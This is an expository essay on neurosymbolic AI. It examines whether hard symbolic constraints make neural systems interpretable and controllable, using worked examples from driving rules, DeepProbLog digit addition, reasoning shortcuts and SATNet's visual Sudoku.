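# Do hard symbolic constraints make neural systems more interpretable and more controllable?

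## How rules are built into neural systems, and the two claims to test

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with explicit rules. A neural network learns by adjusting a large number of numerical weights until its outputs fit the training data, and people cannot read those weights as reasons. A symbolic system, such as a logic program or a constraint solver, applies written rules to named items. A person can follow its steps, but somebody has to write the rules, and such rules handle raw images and sound poorly. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) lists KBANN, a system from 1989, among the first attempts to combine the two. In KBANN, Shavlik and Towell mapped the facts in a set of rules to input neurons and the final conclusions to output neurons.

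Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, describe the field's aim as systems that are "effective, interpretable, reliable, and accountable". Researchers often promise interpretability and reliability together. For example, the project summary in the University of Edinburgh's *Imposing structural constraints on the latent representations learned by deep neural models* (2024) lists more explainable models and compliance with "any desired constraints" as benefits of the same technique. But these are separate claims, and a system could satisfy either one and fail the other. The interpretability claim is that people can read the symbols in the middle of the system and so see why it gave its answer. The control claim is that the system's answers have to obey the rules.

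### The two-part design

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving task that will be the running example here. The input is a dashboard camera image, and the answer is "stop" or "go". A neural network, the concept extractor, takes in the image and outputs a probability for each of two concepts, the named intermediate variables "red light" and "pedestrian". A symbolic layer then applies the system's specification, a written rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian and may go otherwise.

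The network is rarely certain, so the symbolic layer has to combine probabilities. In the most common probabilistic version, which the programming language DeepProbLog made well known, the formula is

P(y | x) = (1/Z) · Σ P(c | x), summed over every c that is consistent with y under the rules.

Here x is the image, y is an answer, and c is a complete combination of concept values, such as "red light, no pedestrian". The probability of an answer is the total probability of the combinations that lead to it. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1.

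Suppose the network gives P(red light) = 0.9 and P(pedestrian) = 0.2, and we treat the two as independent. Both concepts are true with probability 0.18, only the red light with 0.72, only the pedestrian with 0.02, and neither with 0.08. The first three cases require a stop, so P(stop) = 0.92. It is quicker to subtract the probability of the one case in which the car may go from 1, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

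Z is 1 in this example because every combination permits exactly one answer. Z matters once the rules forbid some combinations outright. If we add a third concept, "green light", with probability 0.1, and a rule that the light cannot be red and green at once, the forbidden cases have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 before the rule is applied. Z therefore falls to 0.91, and P(stop) becomes 0.83/0.91, or about 0.912.

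This calculation assumes independence for convenience. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, list the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent among the field's misconceptions, since other models let the concepts depend on one another directly. Their paper came out of an October 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. It is a synthesis of a working group's discussions, not a full survey, but it gives a recent account of what people in the field are prepared to defend, and it includes both claims, with conditions.

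Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compare three general-purpose toolkits and note that in most frameworks the supervision comes from the output of the whole system. For example, the training data might show that the car should have stopped without labelling which images contain a red light. The formula then passes the correction back to the concepts.

We can calculate how large each correction is. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) shows that the derivative of such a sum with respect to one concept's probability is the sum's value when that concept is true minus its value when the concept is false. For "red light" in the example this is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and for "pedestrian" it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An image labelled "stop" therefore pushes "red light" up eight times as hard as "pedestrian", whichever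 of the two is in the picture. The calculation uses only the rule and the network's current predictions, so it does not check whether the output named "red light" detects red lights.

### What the sum costs

Two yes-or-no concepts give four combinations, and k concepts give 2 to the power k. Computer scientists call this kind of sum weighted model counting. It adds up the weights of all the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. In general it is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Maene and colleagues recall that even estimating the sum with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard, and they prove the same for the derivatives used in training.

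The usual remedy is to compile the rules into a circuit once, in advance. Compiling rewrites the formula so that multiplication can replace AND and addition can replace OR. Making this replacement directly in "red light or pedestrian" gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a probability, because the two cases overlap. The equivalent rule "red light, or else no red light and a pedestrian" has two cases that exclude each other, so the same replacement gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. In the circuit, the branches of every OR must exclude one another, and the branches of every AND must share no variables. One pass up through the circuit then gives the probability, and one pass down gives all the derivatives, each in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

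The drawback is the size, which for some rules grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Sampling is another option, and it works better late in training than early. If a formula has n variables and only one satisfying assignment, and the network still gives every variable a probability of one half, a sample is right with probability 2 to the power −n, so nearly every sample is wasted. The odds improve as the network's probabilities move towards the right assignment. When Maene and colleagues trained a system to add handwritten four-digit numbers, the sampled derivatives were useless at first and became close to the exact ones after about 700 training steps. They also prove that as the number of variables grows, the share the network can get wrong while sampling still works shrinks towards zero. Marra and colleagues accept that exact inference is hard but dispute the conclusion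 that neurosymbolic methods cannot scale. How much this difficulty matters seems to depend heavily on the particular rules.

### Three places to put a rule

Where a designer puts a rule in a neural system determines whether it is a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint is built in so that the final output cannot violate it. A soft constraint is encouraged during training, but the finished system may still break it. This distinction predates its use in neural systems. In Markov logic, which attaches weights to logical rules, a rule with a finite weight makes the situations that violate it less likely. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) explains that the rule becomes a purely logical constraint only in the limit of infinite weight.

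**A penalty during training.** The best-known penalty of this type is the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived from a short list of axioms. For a rule α and a network that outputs probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n variables, it is

L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pᵢ).

The sum runs over every assignment that satisfies α. Within each assignment, the first product covers the variables that are true and the second covers those that are false. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs would satisfy the rule. The designer multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary training loss. In the driving example, where the correct answer is "stop", the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If the correct answer were "go", the penalty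 would be −log 0.08, or about 2.5.

The semantic loss depends only on what the rule means, so two equivalent ways of writing it give the same penalty. Fuzzy relaxations, which replace true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, do not always have this property. However, the semantic loss applies the rule only during training, so the trained network can still give "red light" a probability of 0.9 and output "go".

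**A layer that stays active.** The symbolic layer of the driving example is of this type, since any answer that contradicts a combination of concepts receives no probability from that combination. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built a version for rules about the output itself, for instance that a set of chosen map edges must form a connected path. Their layer computes

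P(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

where q is a learned distribution over outputs, c is 1 if the output satisfies the rules and 0 if it does not, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. An invalid output has probability exactly zero, on an image from the training set and on any other.

**A solver in the middle.** The network passes its symbols to a separate program, a solver, which searches for an answer that satisfies the rules. The network can learn even if the solver isn't differentiable. In abductive learning, the solver looks for the concept values closest to the network's own that would have produced the correct answer, and these become training labels. Other methods run the solver several times on slightly altered inputs and use the differences between its outputs to estimate how to adjust the network. A sound solver never returns an answer that breaks the rules, but it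 may return no answer if the network's symbols contradict each other. The designer has to decide whether the system should then repair the symbols or refuse to answer.

Only the layer and the solver, not the penalty, guarantee that the constraints hold on new inputs. Giunchiglia and colleagues write that loss-based methods "obviously cannot guarantee the satisfaction of the constraints". Marconato and colleagues add that even a network whose semantic loss reaches zero in training may violate the constraints on test data. A heavier penalty still gives no guarantee, because it acts only on the training examples.

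The difference is large in practice. Xu and colleagues gave a small network a 4-by-4 grid with some of the edges removed and asked for the shortest path between two points. They had 1,600 examples in all. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiment with more methods, including a variant of the semantic loss with an extra term for the entropy of the network's predictions, and obtained these percentages on the test set:

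| Method | Output is a valid path | Whole path correct | Individual edges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.0 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| Semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 | 83.1 |
| Semantic loss with entropy term | 91.6 | 30.1 | 83.0 |
| Layer that stays active | 100 | 37.6 | 88.5 |

(Xu and colleagues originally measured 69.9% valid paths with the semantic loss.) The plain network gets most edges right but almost never produces a valid path. The penalty helps a great deal but still leaves a quarter of the outputs invalid. The layer guarantees a valid path, but not the correct one, which it finds little more than a third of the time.

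### The argument for interpretability

Yang (2026) makes a recent and unusually explicit case for the first claim in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*. Yang objects to methods that try to explain a network after it has run, and wants systems whose computation passes through readable checkpoints that a person can inspect and change before the output appears. Symbolic components would supply these checkpoints, since their representations are "human-understandable by construction". This position paper reports no experiments.

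1. Each symbol has a name that a person understands, such as "red light".
2. The answer depends on the input only through the symbols.
3. So the trace, meaning the symbols and rules that led to the answer, is faithful: it gives the actual basis of the answer.
4. So a person who reads the trace understands the decision.

Step 1 is true almost trivially, because the programmer chose the names. Step 2 depends on the architecture. It holds for the driving example, where only the two concept probabilities reach the symbolic layer. It fails for a network trained with the semantic loss to output concepts and answer side by side, because that network can compute the answer without using the concepts. It also fails when researchers extract rules from a finished network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that such rules often approximate the network's decision boundary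 without describing its computation.

Step 3 follows wherever step 2 holds, which is a considerable advantage. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) contrasts a symbolic trace, which is "faithful by construction", with a language model's stated reasons for its own decision, which may not reflect what the model computed. Yang proposes testing faithfulness by changing the value of a checkpoint and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A system that satisfies step 2 passes this test automatically, as long as the symbolic layer is the one its designers wrote down.

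A faithful trace can still be hard to read. Suppose the network gives both "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.4. The most likely combination is that neither is present, with probability 0.36, but the other three combinations add up to 0.64, so the formula yields "stop". A display of the most likely symbols would show no red light, no pedestrian and a stopped car. Designs that first settle on the most likely combination and then apply the rule, as abductive learning does, would let the same car go. The complete trace explains the stop and is readable here because it has only four lines, but with twenty concepts it would have about a million. Marra and colleagues accordingly claim that neurosymbolic models can "typically be regarded as interpretable by design" on the condition that the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded.

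They add a second condition, that the neural and symbolic parts agree on what the symbols mean, and this is the premise missing from the list. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if "red light" fires when there is a red light and stays quiet when there is none. A concept's grounding is the link between its name and whatever in the input activates it, and steps 1 to 3 don't guarantee that this link is correct. Suppose the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 came from an image of a pedestrian crossing an empty street with no traffic light. The car correctly stops, but the trace falsely gives a red light as the main reason. The trace is still a completely faithful record of the symbolic computation. A system that reaches correct, rule-abiding answers in this way has found a reasoning shortcut, which later sections examine.

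Marconato and colleagues suggest why the premise so often goes unstated. In an ordinary logic program, a symbol means what the programmer intends because the programmer controls every place where it occurs. Readers expect the same of a system in which a network decides when the symbol is true. Marconato and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of the design, and immediately add that it depends on the grounding.

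Even with good grounding, the explanation covers only half of the system. The trace shows how "red light" led to "stop", but not how several hundred thousand pixels led to "red light". Marra and colleagues say explicitly that explaining this part needs other methods, such as tracing the circuits inside the network. How serious this gap is depends on where the errors come from. In the driving example, the rule is a single line that anyone can check, and nearly all the possible errors occur before it applies.

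### The argument for control

The second claim has a similar structure.

1. A person writes the specification.
2. The construction of the system makes it impossible for the final output to violate the specification.
3. So every output satisfies it, including outputs on inputs that nobody foresaw.
4. So the person controls what the system does, at least in the respects that the specification covers.

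Steps 2 and 3 hold for hard constraints but fail for soft ones. As Marra and colleagues explain, hard constraints enforce compliance, while soft ones only encourage it. Step 4 also requires that the specification express what its author wants, which may be harder than it looks. Suppose the driving rule required only that the car stop for a red light or pedestrian, and left open what to do otherwise. A car that never moved would satisfy it. Marra and colleagues give an example with three images of handwritten digits, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can meet it by labelling every image 0. They also warn of the opposite error, a rule so strict or so mistaken that it forces the system away from good answers.

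Whether control also depends on grounding varies with the rule. It hardly does when the rule covers only the output, as with the paths on the grid, because the edges in the output are the edges the user asked for, and a program can check whether they connect. When the rule refers to concepts, as the driving rule does, the guarantee covers only the network's symbols for them. The car is certain to stop when the symbol "red light" is true, but whether it stops at actual red lights depends on whether the network sets that symbol correctly. Shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions while it runs, also rely on assumptions about perception. The control claim therefore looks less vulnerable to grounding errors than the interpretability claim for rules about outputs, and about equally vulnerable for rules about concepts.

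Control can also mean changing a system after training. A person may want to correct a concept or replace a rule and have the output follow. Such a change is called an intervention, and it reliably changes the output. In the driving example, setting "red light" to false lowers P(stop) from 0.92 to 0.2, and the car goes. This is what the person wanted if the camera had mistaken a red balloon for a traffic light. It is disastrous in the image of the pedestrian on the empty street. The person is right that there is no red light, but the correction removes the system's only strong sign that somebody is in the road.

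### What to measure

Testing the two claims separately takes four measurements.

*Validity* is the share of outputs that satisfy the specification, whether or not they are correct. A hard constraint guarantees 100% validity by construction, so an experiment can only confirm that the code works. With a soft constraint, validity has to be measured.

*Label accuracy* is the share of final answers that are right. When an answer has many parts, the score depends heavily on whether one counts correct parts or correct whole answers. The plain network on the grid got 85.9% of the edges right but 5.6% of the full paths.

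*Concept accuracy* is the share of intermediate concepts that are right. It bears most directly on the missing premise, but it is often the hardest measure to obtain because someone has to label the concepts by hand, at least for a test set. Avoiding that work is one reason to train on final answers alone. Label accuracy can't substitute for concept accuracy, since the image of the pedestrian scores full marks for validity and label accuracy but zero out of two for concept accuracy.

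*The effect of interventions* is the change in the output when a person corrects a concept or edits a rule. The usual way to measure it is to replace some or all of the predicted concepts with the true ones and see how much label accuracy changes. In the pedestrian image, correcting only "red light" turns a right answer into a wrong one, and correcting both concepts restores the right answer.

Published work covers these measurements unevenly. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* cites a 2025 review by Colelough and Regli that found explainability in only 28% of neurosymbolic publications. Mättas and colleagues label each benefit in their survey as measured, proved within a stated scope, merely claimed, or not evaluated.

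## Adding handwritten digits: when the rules fix the meaning of the symbols

In the image of the pedestrian, a right answer was based on wrong symbols. In some tasks, the rules and the training data together rule this out. The best-known example is the addition of handwritten digits, which *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) used to show what its programming language could do. Each training example consists of two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a label that gives the sum of the digits but not the digits themselves. For example, a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 come with the label 8.

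The concept extractor is a small neural network that takes one image at a time and assigns a probability to each of the symbols 0 to 9. The same network processes both images. The symbolic layer contains a single rule, that the answer is the first digit plus the second. This hard constraint guarantees that the answer is consistent with the symbols, but the network has to learn the link between the symbol "3" and pictures of 3s during training.

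### How an error in the sum reaches the digit classifier

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, includes a small example in which the images show a 0 and a 1 and the label is 1. Training on this pair goes as follows.

1. DeepProbLog lists the ways in which the rule can produce the label. There are two, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, so it ignores the symbols 2 to 9.
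2. The network reads the images. Suppose it gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6.
3. The circuit compiled from the rule adds up the two cases: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. This is the probability that the system gives to the correct sum.
4. The loss is −log 0.50, or about 0.69. It would be zero if the system were certain of the correct sum.
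5. The circuit also gives the derivatives. Raising the probability that the first image is a 0 raises the probability of the correct sum at a rate of 0.6, which is the probability that the second image supplies the missing 1. For the first image being a 1, the rate is only 0.2. For the second image the rates are 0.8 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0.
6. Backpropagation, the standard method for passing derivatives back through a network, carries these numbers into the weights. Since one network read both images, its weights receive both corrections added together.

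Once we know that the sum is 1, the case 0 + 1 accounts for 0.48 of the total probability of 0.50, so the first image is a 0 with probability 0.96. The correction to the network's raw score for each symbol equals the symbol's revised probability minus its original one. On the first image that is +0.16 for "0" and −0.06 for "1", and on the second it is +0.36 for "1" and −0.16 for "0". In effect, the network labels its own training images, using the known sum to refine its guesses.

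This also means that a bad guess can reinforce itself. Suppose the network had the two symbols the wrong way round, giving the first image a probability of 0.1 of being a 0 and 0.8 of being a 1, and the second image 0.6 and 0.2. The correct sum would again get a probability of 0.50, and the same calculation would push the network further towards the wrong reading. The network can't learn which symbol is which from 0 + 1 = 1 alone, so it also needs examples such as 0 + 0 = 0.

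On the full task they evidently do. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that sorts pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums, and measured the percentage of correct sums on new images:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |

The advantage is largest when data is scarce. The plain network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits, while the digit classifier has to learn only ten classes. With 300 pairs, however, DeepProbLog's results had a standard deviation of about 25 points across runs. The rule also helped against wrong labels. With 60% of the labels replaced by random sums, DeepProbLog still got 92.9% of the test sums right, compared with 52.7% for the plain network. The trained classifier could also be reused. In a program for adding two-digit numbers,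 it reached 93.4% with no further training, close to the 95.2% of a system trained on such numbers.

These results are now of historical interest, since the exact calculation takes a lot of computation for long sums, and newer systems, such as the one in *Casper* (2026), discussed again in the section on path planning, run on sums of 1,024 images. But the task is still the clearest one for studying grounding. All the scores above are label accuracies. If errors on the two digits are independent, 97.2% correct sums suggest about 98.6% correct digits, but only if the network has learned the intended reading. The next question is whether a different reading could have scored just as well.

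### The condition for success

In general it could. Marconato and colleagues present this as a theorem about non-identifiability, which means that even perfect data would not determine the thing one wants to know. Let f*(x) stand for the true concepts in an input x, f(x) for the concepts that the trained network reports, and β for the function by which the rules turn concepts into an answer. Training on answers has done all it can once β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every input. Now suppose that two different combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, and that this answer occurs in the data. Then

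β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for all x does not imply f(x) = f*(x) for all x.

The proof is a counterexample. Because 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both equal 9, a network that reads every other pair correctly can output "3, 6" whenever it is given a 4 followed by a 5, and still get every sum right. Its loss stays at the minimum, and no amount of additional data of the same kind can expose the error.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count these counterexamples for a network that can learn any function from inputs to concepts. If n combinations of concepts lead to a given answer, the network can read each of them as any of the n, which gives nⁿ possible readings for that answer. Multiplying these numbers across all answers gives the total. In digit addition, the sums 0 and 18 each have one combination and the sum 9 has ten, and the total is about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ readings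 that fit every possible example, only one of which is intended. They conclude that such a network is sure to recover the concepts only if every answer has exactly one combination behind it, which is rarely true in practice.

Why, then, does DeepProbLog learn the digits? The theorem assumes that the network can learn any function of the whole input, and DeepProbLog's classifier can't. It sees one image at a time, so it has no way of calling a 4 a "3" only when a 5 stands next to it. A reading is now just a list that assigns one symbol, a(g), to each digit g. There are 10¹⁰ such lists, and the exact condition for success is that the equations

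a(g) + a(h) = g + h, one for each pair (g, h) in the training data,

have a(g) = g as their only solution. Put in words, the intended reading must be the only one that fits all the training examples.

This assumes that the labels are correct, that training reaches a perfect fit, and that the network treats all images of the same digit alike. The last assumption matters less than it seems to. A network might, for instance, give half its probability to each of two readings, but Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that covers this case for layers in which spreading probability over concepts with different answers always lowers the top score. DeepProbLog's probabilistic layer is of this type, since a network that splits its probability between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 can't assign full probability to either sum. For such layers, if no clear-cut wrong reading fits the data, no mixture of readings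 does either.

### Three sets of training data

In a first example from Marconato and colleagues, the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with any number of different images of these digits. If a(d) is the symbol assigned to images of the digit d, the equation a(4) + a(5) = 9 has ten solutions, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and a(3) + a(2) = 5 has six. The two equations share no digits, so any solution of one can be combined with any solution of the other, and 60 assignments fit. One of the 59 wrong ones reads 4 as "3", 5 as "6", 3 as "1" and 2 as "4", which gets both sums right even though all four digits are wrong. Requiring different digits to get different symbols would still leave 36 assignments.

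The example 5 + 5 = 10 gives a(5) = 5, and 4 + 5 = 9 then gives a(4) = 4. The six possibilities for 3 and 2 remain until we add 5 + 3 = 8, which gives a(3) = 3 and therefore a(2) = 2.

The example 5 + 5 = 10 is useful because it has only one unknown. If every digit also appears paired with itself, the equations include 2a(g) = 2g for every g, so a(g) = g. The ten doubles, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 9 + 9 = 18, therefore fix the meaning of all ten symbols. The full MNIST task contains them, so only the intended reading fits. Doubles aren't necessary, since 1 + 2 = 3, 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 3 = 4 together also have just one solution, but doubles make the argument shorter.

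Marconato and colleagues also describe a result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth that extends this to networks that are only nearly perfect. If doubling different digits always gives different answers, and the same classifier reads each image separately, then the error on digits approaches zero as the error on sums does. For sums of two digits, the error on digits is at most on the order of the square root of the error on sums. This is a weak guarantee, because with a 1% error on sums, the bound allows an error on the order of 10% on digits. The number of examples needed for a given digit accuracy also grows quickly with the number of digits in each sum.

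A small change to the rule undoes all this. Suppose the label gives only the last digit of the sum, so that 7 + 8 counts as 5. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 10. Now let the network shift every digit by 5, reading 0 as "5", 1 as "6", 5 as "0" and so on. Each sum contains two shifts, which add up to 10 and vanish from the last digit:

(g + 5) + (h + 5) = g + h + 10 ≡ g + h (mod 10).

Every possible training example fits this reading, including doubles. Doubles alone now restrict a(g) only to g or g + 5 (mod 10), which would leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 readings. Pairs of different digits require the same option for all ten digits, so exactly two readings remain. A network that has learned the wrong one has a label accuracy of 100% and a concept accuracy of zero. More pairs would not rule out the wrong reading, but a single image labeled with its digit would.

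Marconato and colleagues give the smallest case of this kind, with the digits 0 and 1 and addition modulo 2 (XOR). Swapping the two symbols leaves every answer unchanged. If the label is instead the ordinary sum (0, 1 or 2), the swap changes some of the answers. In both versions the rule is correct, the data is complete and a person can follow every step of the reasoning. The versions differ only in how much one can infer about the digits from the answer.

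### Shortcuts as extra solutions

The examples above all involve solving equations, which suggests that a program could look for shortcuts before anybody trains a network. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, tie learnability to whether a constraint satisfaction problem derived from the task has a unique solution. Solving such a problem means finding values for variables that meet a list of conditions. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) develop the idea in detail in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Their variables are the network's outputs, the values are the concept names, and the conditions come from the rules and the labels. Any solution other than the intended one is a shortcut.

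A problem can have extra solutions when it splits into disconnected parts. Takemura and colleagues take the digits 0 to 3 with only two equations, a(0) + a(3) = 3 and a(1) + a(2) = 3, and require that different digits get different symbols. Eight readings are possible, because either equation can use the symbols 0 and 3 while the other uses 1 and 2, and each pair can appear in either order (2 × 2 × 2). Fixing a(1) = 1 also fixes a(2), but a(0) and a(3) can still be swapped, so that part needs a label too.

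Symmetry in the rules can also allow more than one solution. For example, the only conditions on three digits might be that a(1) comes one step after a(0) and a(2) one step after a(1), counting modulo 3. These conditions connect all three digits, but rotating the symbols gives two more solutions. One label is enough to rule these out, because it determines the other two digits. Sudoku, the subject of the next section, has a much larger symmetry of this kind, since its rules allow any renaming of the nine digits.

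Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, swapping two symbols never turns one solution into another. Passing this swap test does not rule out shortcuts, however. The test misses the rotation because it moves three symbols at once, and it misses the shift by 5 because that exchanges five pairs of symbols together. Finding a simple condition that guarantees a unique solution is still an open problem. Even disconnected parts are harmless if the conditions within each part are strong enough.

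The general alternative is an exhaustive check. A known shortcut is easy to confirm by checking that it satisfies the conditions. Showing that there is none is coNP-complete, or as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the weighted sums in the previous section, and finding the smallest set of extra labels that removes them is NP-hard. These results describe the worst case. On eight benchmark tasks with between 2 and 21 network outputs, a logic solver took between 0.29 and 0.53 seconds per task, though the researchers set it to stop after 10,000 solutions, a limit it reached on four tasks. The limit doesn't affect the check for whether a task has shortcuts, since one wrong solution is enough to prove that it does.

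The theorems of Takemura and colleagues cover only one-to-one readings, in which no two digits share a symbol. They defend this restriction as natural for classification, but ordinary training on sums does not impose it. One of their benchmarks, MNIST-Half, uses the digits 0 to 4 and the examples 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It has no one-to-one shortcuts, so it passes the restricted check. A network that may use a symbol twice has two shortcuts. It still reads 0 and 1 correctly, but it can read 2, 3 and 4 as "3", "2" and "3", or as "4", "1" and "2". The researchers report the solver's counts with and without the restriction, and the unrestricted count is the relevant one for a network without a built-in one-to-one constraint.

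### When the answer is also an image

The one-to-one restriction also leaves out the simplest shortcut, described in the previous section, in which a network labels every image 0. Manhaeve and colleagues encountered this when they replaced the numerical label with a third image, whose digit is the sum of the first two. Without any countermeasure, their network quickly settled on this shortcut.

The equations are now a(g) + a(h) = a(g + h), for all digits g and h whose sum is at most 9. Setting g and h to 0 gives a(0) = 0. Adding 1 repeatedly gives a(2) = 2a(1), a(3) = 3a(1) and so on up to a(9) = 9a(1). Since no symbol can stand for a number larger than 9, a(1) must be 0 or 1. So the rule allows only two readings, the intended one and one in which every symbol means 0. In the original task, the numerical labels exclude the second, because 0 + 0 cannot equal a label such as 8.

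To steer the network away from reading every image as zero, the researchers added a penalty for using the ten symbols unevenly within a batch of images. The network still collapsed with a penalty weight of 2, sometimes found the right digits with 4, and found them consistently with 8. The penalty contains no information about what any digit looks like. It works here because the only wrong reading gives every image the same symbol, which is the most uneven use possible. It would not prevent the shift by 5, which uses all ten symbols equally often if the digits themselves are equally common.

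When several readings fit and none has an advantage, the outcome seems to depend largely on luck. In another experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues, each image showed two different coins and was labelled only with whether they had landed on the same side. Two networks had to learn to read one coin each. Four readings fit, because either network can read either coin, and both networks can swap "heads" and "tails" together. Out of 100 training runs, 56 didn't solve the task, 11 reached the intended reading and 33 reached one of the other three. The intended reading made up a quarter of the successful runs, as expected from a random choice among four. With ten additional examples that also labelled the side of one coin, 92 out of 100 runs reached the intended reading.

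## Sudoku from images: a solver that needs its symbols named

In the coin experiment, four readings of the images fitted the data, whereas the rules of Sudoku alone allow 362,880. A Sudoku board is a 9-by-9 grid in which each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. In visual Sudoku, the filled cells contain images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The system has to read them and complete the board, so the concepts are the digits in the filled cells and the answer is the digits in the empty ones. A programmer supplied the rule in digit addition, but the system that made visual Sudoku a standard test had to learn the rules as well as read the digits.

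### A layer that learns the rules

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. It represents a Sudoku board with 729 yes-or-no variables, such as "row 1, column 1 holds a 3". The rules of Sudoku become clauses, such as "cell A does not hold a 3, or cell B does not hold a 3". Finding the assignment that satisfies the most clauses is a problem called MAXSAT. A conventional solver receives the clauses as a table with one row per clause and one column per variable. An entry is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains the variable's negation, and 0 otherwise. SATNet instead learns these entries as adjustable numbers.

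Gradient descent works by small changes, which a variable that is either true or false doesn't allow. SATNet therefore gives each variable an arrow of length 1, written vᵢ, and compares it with an arrow v⊤ that stands for "true":

P(variable i is true) = arccos(−vᵢ · v⊤) / π.

The probability is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, one half if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposed. The layer fixes the arrows for the filled cells and turns the others, one at a time, to make the sum

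Σ (sᵢ · sⱼ)(vᵢ · vⱼ)

as small as possible, where sᵢ is the column of the table for variable i. In the clause about cells A and B, both entries are −1. Their product is positive, so the clause pushes the two arrows apart, which makes it hard for both cells to hold a 3. Wang and colleagues worked out how the final arrows change with the table and the inputs. Training can therefore correct the rules and also a digit classifier placed in front of the layer.

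Wang and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 Sudoku boards and tested it on 1,000, with 36.2 filled cells on average. When the filled cells were given as symbols, SATNet completed 98.3% of the test boards, compared with 15.1% for the better of two convolutional networks. It also scored 98.3% when the variables were shuffled in the same way for every board, so it did not depend on the layout of the grid. When the filled cells were given as images, it completed 63.2%. The researchers compared this with a ceiling of 74.7%, the chance that a classifier with 99.2% accuracy reads 36.2 digits without a mistake.

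SATNet learns its clauses and solves the problem only approximately, so it does not impose a hard constraint. But the result suggested that a single system could learn from examples both what the digits are and how Sudoku works.

### The labels that leaked

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found a flaw in the published code. The training loss covered all 81 cells, so it had two parts:

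loss = Σ (errors in filled cells) + Σ (errors in empty cells).

SATNet passes the filled cells through unchanged. If they are given as symbols, the first sum is zero. If they are given as images, the classifier's predictions pass through, and the first sum compares each prediction with the correct digit. In effect, the classifier received a label for every image, as in ordinary supervised training.

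Chang and colleagues removed the first sum and left everything else unchanged. Over ten runs, accuracy stayed at 97.6% on symbolic boards but fell to 0% on visual boards, where the classifier never did better than chance. Even with the leak, eight of their ten runs failed, which brought the average down to 11.9%, far below the published 63.2%. In the two successful runs, the layer began to complete boards only after the classifier had learned the digits.

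### Why the rules leave the names open

Swapping every 3 and 7 on a completed board leaves it valid, because cells that held different digits still do, so every row, column and box still contains all nine. The same is true for each of the 9! = 362,880 ways of renaming the digits. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives the number of valid boards as 6.67 × 10²¹, and these fall into families of 362,880 that differ only in the names of the digits. In the notation used for digit addition, the rules require only that a(g) ≠ a(h) for any two different digits, and every one-to-one reading satisfies this. This is a very regular case of the non-identifiability described in the previous section.

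The labels on the empty cells can reveal which digit each shape represents. Suppose a row contains eight images and one empty cell with the label 3. A person who can tell the nine shapes apart but doesn't know their names can see which shape is missing and conclude that it is a 3. Doing this for eight different digits names all nine, because the last shape must be the remaining digit.

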